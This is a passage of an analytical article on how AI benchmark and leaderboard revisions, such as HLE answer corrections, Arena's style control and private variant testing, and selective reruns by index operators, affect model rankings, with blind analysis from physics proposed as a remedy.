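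Even at the lowest of these estimates, wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. If 15% of the keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, it can't score above 85%. A model that scores 10% would lose 15 of its 90 missing points to wrong keys, or a sixth. A model that scores 61%, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the old questions, would lose 15 of 39, or more than a third.

### What corrected answers did to the order

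In February 2026 Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba released a corrected version of the whole test. Outside experts checked each question, several language models tried it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. The reviewers accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. They could not establish whether the other 689 were sound, so they kept those in the set with the label "uncertain".

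These counts make the test's scoring look less reliable than it was, because many repairs changed only the written explanation of an answer, which graders don't normally use. For five of the seven models in the results, the gain on the whole test is 26% of the gain on the questions where the team changed the problem or the answer, which suggests that those questions make up about a quarter of the test.

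The table gives both sets of scores, for questions without images.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
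| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points on the whole test, and the only change in the order was that Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied. This is roughly what one would expect if wrong answer keys lower the score of every model that answers correctly. The average gain was almost twice as large as with Math-Verify, yet the ranking changed less.

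On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first, and DeepSeek went from last to just above Grok. Those questions are a quarter of the test, only about 600, so GPT-5.2's final lead of 2 points over Opus 4.6 could easily be noise. Its move from almost 6 points behind Opus 4.6 to 2 ahead is harder to explain by chance.

The corrections may have favoured some models. Language models helped to identify suspect questions and proposed repairs, so if one of the tested models was among them, it may have had an advantage on the questions it helped to fix. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The team's company, Alibaba, also makes Qwen, but Qwen3-Max gained slightly less than the average model, so there is no sign in the results that the team favoured its own company.

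HLE-Diamond, the original makers' cleaned version of HLE, has both corrected answers and a different selection of questions, so its scores can't be used to tell how the corrected answers alone affected the ranking.

Artificial Analysis reports that the leaders on the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 78% on the reasoning half. On the knowledge half, Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%, which accounts for all of Opus's 4-point overall lead. Their order therefore depends on 500 answers about specialist facts, the kind of answer FutureHouse found unreliable in the original version.

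## Changing the rules on leaderboards built from human votes

A leaderboard built from human votes has no answer key, so its operator can't regrade a disputed answer. The operator can only change which votes count, which models may enter, and how votes are turned into ratings.

The best-known leaderboard of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* describes the procedure. A visitor asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names.

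### From votes to ratings

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. As with Elo ratings, only the gap between two models' ratings matters. If A has rating a and B has rating b, the usual Elo-style formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Suppose model A has a rating of 1300 and model B has 1200. The chance that A wins is 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%. If a third model, C, has a rating of 1150, A should beat it about 70% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. A program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely.

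As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly ±22 points.

### Style control

In August 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model, was 16th. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, opened LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) by asking why GPT-4o mini was so good and why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. It suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers, and it added four measures of style to the regression:

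ln(p/(1 − p)) = sA − sB + c1·z1 + c2·z2 + c3·z3 + c4·z4

Here p is the chance that A beats B, and sA and sB are the two models' strengths (one unit of strength is about 174 rating points). Without the last four terms, this is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. The z terms compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. LMSYS then normalised these values to make the four coefficients comparable.

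The program estimates the style coefficients and the model strengths together. If voters tend to pick the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the length coefficient accounts for that tendency, and a model gets credit only for wins beyond those its style predicts.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, so that 1 means one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of 43 rating points. Between otherwise equal models, it would win 56% of the votes.

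The table gives ranks before and after the correction. Models could share a rank if their scores were too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
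| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |

The two small models fell most and Claude 3 Opus rose most, which is consistent with users' complaints. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own table that model is sixth both times and gains one place on hard prompts.

LMSYS called length the dominant factor and formatting secondary, which matches the regression coefficients. But controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it up only two. A small coefficient can still matter a lot for a model whose formatting is unusual. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and headers, so the regression measures the combined effect of style better than it separates length from formatting.

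In April 2025 the operators extended style control to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes. By October 2026 style control was the default view of the text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. But in August 2025 the operators noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, and they made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings the default on the search leaderboard while they studied why, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

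### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", in an announcement that Willison reproduced. This version ranked second. LMArena then tested the version that people could download, and it ranked 32nd, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked above it.

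LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was updating its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the result did not apply to the downloadable model.

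Each rank may have been accurate for the version LMArena tested, but readers took the first to be the rank of the released model. Style control would not have prevented this mistake, since it lowered the experimental version only to fifth. Either style control did not adjust for much of what Meta had tuned, or the two versions also differed in substance.

The fall to 32nd also makes the released model look weaker than it was. The Decoder noted that many scores on the list were very close, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 models in Epoch's own index at the time.

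In the same week, Artificial Analysis fixed its grader to accept multiple-choice replies worded "The best answer is A". This raised Llama 4 Scout's score from 36 to 43 and that of Maverick, the larger model, from 49 to 50. Artificial Analysis could regrade answers it already had, but LMArena had to collect new votes because votes for one version of a model don't establish how people would rate another.

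The site later adopted rules that address the Maverick case. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated 30 April 2026, requires a developer that wants a model ranked before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

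### Private testing and access to votes

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's practices favoured a few large developers. They analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

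"The Leaderboard Illusion" reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google tested ten between January and March, and academic labs tested none. A developer could see the ratings of all its variants and publish only the one it preferred.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to data. A developer that runs its own model receives every question the site sends to that model, so more battles give it more training data. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

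Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of this data to find out whether it helps. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't apply to its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard, but that describes how existing models rank, and a model trained on Arena questions could gain more on one than on the other. The experiment does show that the data helps with questions like those in ArenaHard.

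LMArena also disputed the paper's figures for open models. It said the paper gave them only 8.8% of the leaderboard's battles, while LMArena's own count was 40.9%. The low figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists 8.9% for those and 29.7% for open-weights models, and the total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's count.

The operators denied favouring anyone. They said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that the rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But they also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. They also said they had always published results only for publicly available models, though the experimental Maverick does not appear to have met that condition.

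### How much private testing raises a score

The two sides gave very different estimates of what a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. If the variants' measured ratings follow a bell curve, the expected gain is the standard deviation of those ratings times a number that depends only on how many variants there are. This number is 1.54 for 10 variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The last column below shows how large the standard deviation would have to be for each estimate to be right.

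| Estimate | Variants | Expected gain | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 points | 27 |
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 points | 65 |
| LMArena | 50, with 3,000 votes | About 11 points | 5 |

The paper's two figures are inconsistent. The operators' *Feedback on Figure 7* criticised a simulation that drew ratings from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, but the paper's main text describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit. The 100-point figure may therefore be left over from an earlier version.

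LMArena's estimate comes from a simulation of identical submissions. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points from chance alone, close to the 5 in the table. So 11 points is a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck. But a developer's variants usually differ in training, and the best of them may really win more votes.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting the same small Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. But a developer that publishes the higher score still benefits from it. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. Submitting different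 variants should therefore produce a larger gain than 11 points, though two pairs of models are too few to tell how much larger.

The operators also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. This is true of the part that comes from luck, which should shrink by about half if a model had 3,000 votes in testing and gets 3,000 more after release. The part that comes from a real difference between variants remains, and LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. It is good if the variant that wins the most votes is also the most useful one, but Maverick is a reason to doubt that it always is.

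### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the site's rules as of October 2026.

| Recommendation | Rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted; the developer gets the results privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; developers may test several if the site has capacity |
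| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weights and open-source models | Not adopted; reasons for retirement include age, price and score |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty the most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted in June 2025 |

In July 2025 the operators also improved the regression's existing adjustment for how often each model appears, which gives less weight to frequent battles so that a high sampling rate does not distort the ratings. In September they began tagging any model that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it received enough new votes after its release. This went further than their original promise, which covered only cases with more than ten variants in parallel. But the tag doesn't show how many variants the developer tried, and that number determines how much luck to expect.

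Progress on releasing data is less clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year. The October 2026 policy promises only "a fraction of the data". It still says outsiders can audit the leaderboard using public data, but they could not reproduce every rating from only some of the votes.

In November 2025 the site also changed how it displays ranks. Arena explained that every model now has its own rank, shown next to the range of ranks its confidence interval allows. This doesn't change any score, but it makes a one-place lead look less meaningful when the two models' ranges overlap.

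Arena continued to revise the rules in 2026. By October it had limited the leaderboard to developers' own foundation models that are available worldwide, and had removed the sentence in the April policy that let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in its changelog.

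The largest change to the votes themselves came in May, when Arena began to count votes from the 10% of ordinary chats it had been turning into battles. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry regression, as LMSYS had done for style.

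Arena also has a leaderboard for agents, launched in June, that uses what happens in users' sessions as well as votes. One of its measures, steerability, at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 15 would have scored better than one that made two and fixed one. In September Arena changed the measure to count turns without mistakes as well, saying the old version had missed an advantage of the newest models. The flaw is clear from the definition alone, regardless of which models gain from the change. In November Arena tied agent scores to a set of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, so that a model's score would not fall just because stronger models had joined. Artificial Analysis had re-anchored one of its Elo scales in September for a similar reason.

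### Whether style is a bias

Few people would object to correcting for whether an answer appears on the left or right, because position doesn't change its quality and any effect on the vote is therefore an error. It is less obvious that the effects of length and formatting are errors, because both are part of what the user receives.

The case for treating style as a bias is that voters often can't check whether an answer is right, and may take length and neat formatting as signs of quality. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. If Arena voters behave the same way, a developer can raise a model's rank by training it to write longer answers, which take more of users' time and money without being any more accurate.

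However, headings can make a long answer easier to use, and an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this problem. Its analysis is observational, so if longer answers also tend to be better, the regression will attribute some of their quality to length. The regression also applies the same length coefficient to every model, so it deducts as much for a useful explanation as for padding. Arena similarly warns that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

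LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could, for example, show users the same content in a short and a long version. This would measure how strongly style affects votes, but it wouldn't show whether the effect is a bias, because people may have good reasons to prefer the longer version. To find out, the operators would also need to know whether the answers were correct and whether they had helped the user.

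Until someone collects that evidence, the better rating depends on what the reader wants to know. The style-controlled rating estimates which model would win if both wrote answers of the same length and format, which is useful to a company that will set the format through its own instructions. The uncorrected rating is closer to the experience of someone who will use a chatbot in its default style. Style control is the more sensible default for judging which model is more capable, because a developer can change a model's formatting much more easily than its knowledge or reasoning.

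## When only surprising results are checked

Many revisions begin with a score that looks wrong. LMSYS added style control after GPT-4o mini ranked higher than users expected, and Hugging Face replaced its mathematics grader after Qwen's models scored lower than expected. Looking for a fault after such a result is reasonable, but an operator that looks only then will miss faults that produce scores that match expectations.

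### Why a surprise is a good place to look

Suppose one evaluation run in ten has a serious fault, and other good tests have already shown that a new model is better than its predecessor. Suppose also that 10% of sound runs show no gain, because of noise or because they cover other skills, and that 60% of faulty runs show no gain. Out of 100 runs, 9 of the 90 sound ones and 6 of the 10 faulty ones will show no gain. Seeing no gain therefore raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 6 in 15, or 40%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why disagreement with other tests is a good reason to check a run, even though the run may well be fine.

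Such checks have found real faults, including the Microsoft Azure software that ignored the effort setting and the DROP grader that misread numbers. In both cases people could explain how the fault lowered the score, so the argument for the repair did not depend on the new ranking.

Agreement among other tests is strong evidence only if the tests are reasonably independent. Three websites that repeat a developer's own figure count as one measurement. The tests also have to cover roughly the same abilities as the one that disagrees. A model that has improved mainly at mathematics may score higher on a mathematics test but no higher on an index of office work, and both scores would be correct.

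### How other measures placed GPT-6 Astra

Artificial Analysis's tie between Astra and Sol conflicted most clearly with Epoch AI's index. Lee reported that Astra ranked first on that index, Claude Fable 5.1 second and Sol third. The table compares the three models on several measures. Its two rows for Artificial Analysis's own test runs use figures from 9 September, after the revision.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
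|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| Epoch AI's general index | 166 | 162 | 164 |
| Epoch AI's software engineering index | 164 | – | 167 |
| Coding Agent Index at launch | 67 | 65 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's figures on 4 September | 97.6% | 83% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis's run | 59% | 40% | 52% |
| DeepSWE, best published results | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% |
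| DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis's run | 68% | 72% | – |

Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for earlier leading models extend roughly 2 points either way. If the intervals here are the same width and the errors are independent, Astra's 4-point lead over Sol is about 2.3 standard errors, and its 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 is about 1.2. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 4 points is three or four months of normal progress. The lead over Sol is decent evidence that Astra was better, but little evidence of a generational leap.

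The Coding Agent Index is weaker evidence, because a 2-point lead is small and the same firm runs both indexes. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis had Astra at 62 and Sol at 55 on the coding index, a 7-point gap that came mostly from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of questions about code. Both scores had fallen since launch, which suggests that the firm had changed that index's tests too, so the larger lead isn't independent support for the September revision.

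Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points on its software engineering index. On DeepSWE, the best published results listed by the software company MindStudio put Astra 1.4 points ahead of Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured it 4 points behind. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the standard error of either gap is about 6 points if the two scores are independent, and both gaps are too small to show which model is better.

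Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis could also disagree without either being at fault. Artificial Analysis's index had not included a dedicated mathematics test since January, so Astra's gain in mathematics barely counted. Epoch AI's index leaves out Elo-style benchmarks because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so a result like Astra's fall on GDPval-AA wouldn't count. Epoch AI also takes some scores, mainly on older benchmarks, from developers' own reports, so its index is not fully independent of them.

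Developers' own figures can also be unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, but OpenAI changed Fable 5.1's from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% by the next day. Astra's lead went from about 10 points to about 20 and then to about 15. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected the models people could use.

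These other measures gave Artificial Analysis good reason to look for faults on 3 September. They did not show that its index was broken, because noise and a different choice of tests could also have produced the tie.

### What selective reruns do to the average

Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor. The measured difference between them has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the new model comes out ahead half the time. The operator publishes any result that puts the new model ahead. If the new model comes out behind, the operator suspects a fault, reruns the test independently and publishes the second result, whatever it is.

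The reruns average zero, so they add nothing to the average published difference. The positive first results average about 1.6 points and make up half of all cases. The average published difference is then 0.5 × 1.6, or about 0.8 points of bias in the new model's favour.

If the new model really is better by m points and the error has standard deviation s, the formula is:

average published difference = m + s·φ(m/s)

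Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a true gain of 2 points, φ(1) is 0.242, so the bias is 2 × 0.242, or about 0.5 points. It is smaller than before because the new model comes out behind only 16% of the time, so there are fewer bad results to replace. With a true gain of 4 points, the bias falls to about 0.1. Selective reruns therefore distort close comparisons most, which are the ones that decide the top few places on a leaderboard.

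The size of the bias also depends on what the operator does with the first result:

| Operator's rule | Average lead if the models are equal | Average lead if the true gain is 2 | How often the new model is ahead if they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the first result | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| If behind, rerun once and publish the average of both runs | 0.4 | 2.2 | 63% |
| If behind, rerun once and publish the second run | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75% |
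| If behind, keep rerunning until ahead | 1.6 | 2.6 | 100% |
| Always run twice and publish the average | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |

Keeping the first result in an average halves the bias. Running every comparison twice removes it and also reduces the noise.

An operator can follow one of the biased rules without intending to be dishonest. Each rerun looks reasonable because a bad run might be faulty, but treating good runs differently creates the bias.

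Some developers may do the same with their own scores. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing. They did not show that OpenAI had done this, and its changes did not all favor its own models. It raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a healthcare test, and it cut Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% before restoring the original figure. According to a disclaimer on the launch page, the scores are the maximum at any effort setting, which adds a related bias. If a model is equally good at two settings and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the higher score will be 1.1 points too high on average.

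### Faults that flatter a model

The same problem affects lasting faults, which a rerun would reproduce. Suppose 100 new models are all equal to their predecessors, but faults lower the scores of 20 by 4 points and raise those of another 20 by 4 points. If the operator investigates only the disappointing models and repairs every fault it finds, the 100 models will score an average of 0.8 points higher than their predecessors.

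Physicists have long worried about this. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005), point to four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s that were all about 17 km/s too low. One explanation is that researchers searched for errors until they got a value close to the accepted one, then stopped. Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common bias in their field.

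They also compared past measurements of four quantities in particle physics, including the neutron's lifetime, with the average published before each measurement and with the modern value. Their statistic, χ², divides each distance by its uncertainty and adds up the squares. Chance alone would give about 83. It was 131 for the earlier averages and 250 for the modern values, so the measurements lay closer to what people already believed. This doesn't prove that expectations caused the pattern, because successive experiments may have shared a technique with an undiscovered flaw.

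The September repairs to the Intelligence Index follow a similar pattern. Version 4.2 repaired or adjusted three of the four tests on which Astra had fallen below Sol, and none of the other five. If Artificial Analysis had picked three of the nine tests at random, all three would have come from those four only about 5% of the time.

One innocent explanation is that a real fault can cause a model to fall, so we would expect to find some faults in the tests where Astra did badly. The calculation also comes from looking for a pattern after the event. But other tests in the index had faults too. In October Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience, the test that had given Astra its largest known gain over Sol. Those errors may not have helped Astra, but they stayed in the index for seven weeks after the repairs to SciCode and AA-LCR.

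### Which revisions avoid the bias

An operator can avoid this bias by looking for faults in every model's results, applying any repair to all models, and committing to it before seeing the new ranking. For example, an operator could hand-check 50 rejected and 50 accepted answers from each model at every launch. Wrongly rejected answers would show that the grader is too strict, and wrongly accepted ones would show that it is too lenient. If the operator checks only a disappointing model's rejected answers, any corrections can only raise that model's score.

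Applying a repair to every model makes the repaired test fair. On SciCode, any model that wrote slow but correct code gets its points back. But if the operator looked for faults only in the tests where the new model did badly, other tests may still have faults that hurt older models. The CORE-Bench correction was less fair, because the Princeton team corrected only Opus 4.5's score for the faulty grading.

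Some faults are so clear that it matters little how the operator found them. Examples include a time limit that stops correct programs on a test of correctness, and Arena's old steerability measure. The operator should fix such faults even if a surprising result prompted the check, and then check the other tests too.

A choice among new tests is much harder to defend if the operator already knows the results. Suppose five tests are equally suitable for an index. A new model and an existing one are equal on average across such tests, but the gap between them on any one test varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the operator picks the test that most favors the new model, that model will lead on it by an average of 5.8 points. At a weight of 15%, this adds almost 0.9 points to its lead on the index. Rerunning the test won't remove the advantage if the model really is better at those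 particular tasks.

Artificial Analysis was in this position with AA-Briefcase in September, when it already had Astra's results on that test. If it had announced the tests and weights in July, nobody would have had to ask whether those results influenced its choice.

### When a test has to agree

An operator may start to judge a test by whether it ranks models in the expected order. The test can then no longer show that a new model hasn't improved on the old one.

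The earlier example shows how selective reruns make a ranking less informative. Suppose a reader thinks the new model is equally likely to be 2 points better or exactly equal. If the operator always publishes the first result, the new model will come out ahead 84% of the time if it is better and 50% of the time if it is equal. After seeing it ahead, the reader should raise the chance that it is better from 50% to 63%. With one selective rerun, the new model will come out ahead 97% or 75% of the time, and the reader should raise the chance only to 57%. If the operator keeps rerunning until the new model is ahead, it will always come out ahead, so the reader should stay at 50%.

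The same happens if the operator changes the tests until the ranking looks right. The new index may contain better tasks, but its agreement with expectations is no longer evidence for those expectations or about other indexes. If Artificial Analysis had adjusted its weights to match Epoch AI's order, the later agreement between the two indexes would count as one measurement, and nobody could use it to judge whether a third index was wrong.

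A surprisingly low score can be the most useful result in an index. Astra used about half as many steps as Sol on GDPval-AA and did worse. A company that wants a model to produce long documents would want to know that, even if Astra did better on every other test.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have a remedy called blind analysis, which Roodman defines in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* as measuring something without looking at the answer. In 1932 Frank Dunnington needed an angle of about 340° in his apparatus to measure a property of the electron. He asked his machinist to build it close to that angle without revealing the exact value. Dunnington could then look for errors and make corrections, but he couldn't calculate the result until he learned the angle.

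Modern experiments often hide the answer with a random number. In the KTeV experiment, which studied particles called kaons, software added an unknown constant to the result. It also reversed the sign at random, so the researchers could not tell whether a correction had moved the true value up or down. They had to remove the sign reversal early to assess some of the errors, but they kept the constant hidden until a week before they announced the result.

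Other experiments hide part of the data. In a search for a rare event, physicists may hide the region where it would appear, choose their selection rules using the other data, and only then look at the hidden region. They can also develop the whole analysis on a small sample and then apply it to the rest.

Klein and Roodman write that blind analysis prevents only the bias that comes from knowing the answer, so it doesn't correct a faulty instrument. It can also delay the discovery of something obvious. They say that researchers who find a mistake after revealing the result should fix it and report which changes they made afterwards. In Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, some scientists question whether the method is worth the extra time and complexity, although Roodman calls it "pretty standard" in particle physics.

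### Could a leaderboard do this?

Leaderboard staff could use hidden constants when they check the harness and grader. A program would replace the models' names with codes and add a different hidden constant to each model's score. Suppose Astra and Sol both have 61, and their constants are +3.7 and −1.2. The staff would see 64.7 and 59.8. If they correct a time limit and the first score rises to 65.7, they can see that the repair added a point to that model's score, but not that it broke a tie. They would finish all the repairs before the program removed the constants.

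The staff would also have to read answers without knowing which model wrote them. Klein and Roodman warn that their methods don't work if people accept or reject individual events by eye, because the reviewer can see how each decision affects the result. Removing the model's name helps, but its style, its cost or the number of steps it takes may still identify it. Reviewers could mix answers from many models and judge each one only against the task.

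New tests need a different approach, since developers often publish their own results on them at launch. An operator could choose the tests and weights using only older models, publish the list, and then test the newest models. This is close to treating the newest models as hidden data. It would have come too late for version 4.2, but it could work for a later version if the operator chooses the tests before the next major launch and doesn't change them afterward.

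Blinding would be hardest on launch day, when everyone knows which model is new and wants a score within hours. For every major model, including those that score well, an operator could publish a preliminary score from the existing method and run the blind checks over the following week. These checks would cost money, particularly on long agent tasks, but checking a random sample of runs would be much cheaper than repeating them all.

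Blind checks would not have solved the whole problem with Astra. An index without a mathematics test will not show a gain in mathematics, however carefully its operator checks the grading. An operator that then decides to add such a test already knows which model will benefit, so it should say so and publish the scores with and without the test.

A gravity experiment at the University of California, Irvine, is a good precedent for this. Only someone outside the team knew the exact value of one of the masses until the analysis was complete. When the team later improved the analysis, it published both the new result and the one from before the improvements. Artificial Analysis could have done the same for Astra and Sol by keeping their tie at 61 on the page beside the new 4-point lead, with a note that it chose the new tests after seeing the tie.

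## Comparing scores across versions

Even if a page showed both results for Astra, readers still couldn't compare them directly. At the same effort setting, Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5, all within eight weeks. A reader who subtracted these scores would conclude that the model got 8 points worse in under a week and later regained 4 points.

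For version 5, Artificial Analysis upgraded four of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 and removed the other five, so the difference between 61 and 57 doesn't measure anything.

It might seem that a fixed correction would solve this, but different models moved by different amounts:

| Revision | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1.1 to v4.3 | GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
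| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| v4.3.2 to v5 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |

No formula can convert version 4.1.1 scores to version 4.3 scores the way one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the two versions don't measure the same thing. Astra and Sol both scored 61 on version 4.1.1 but were 6 points apart on version 4.3.

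### Rerunning the old models

The most direct remedy is to run every model on the new version and compare only the new results. This works only if the operator can still get the same models and afford to run them. If only the grading has changed, the operator can regrade the stored answers, as Artificial Analysis did for every model on CritPt v2 in November.

New tests need new runs, which are expensive. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Astra produced 54.3 million output tokens in version 5. At OpenAI's list price, those tokens would cost about $2,700, excluding input. Astra's average cost per task rose from $3.26 in version 4.3 to $6.24 in version 5. Most older models are cheaper to run than Astra, but there are hundreds of them.

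After a method change, operators tend to rerun only the models people still ask about, which shortens the history of comparable scores. Globaia, which publishes charts about the development of AI, used the Intelligence Index to show progress since 2023. It switched to Epoch AI's index in November because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models.

A leaderboard can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn, even if it can afford to. If the model is still available, a rerun tests it as its host serves it today, which may differ from how it ran at launch.

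### Publishing both versions for a while

An operator can also keep the old version running alongside the new one for a few months. Each new model then gets two scores, so readers can see how the revision affects it, and the old trend line continues until the new version has some history.

Running the old version alongside the new one works only while the old version is still a decent test. If the best models have saturated it, or developers have trained on its questions, more months of scores add little. The operator also has to pay for two sets of runs.

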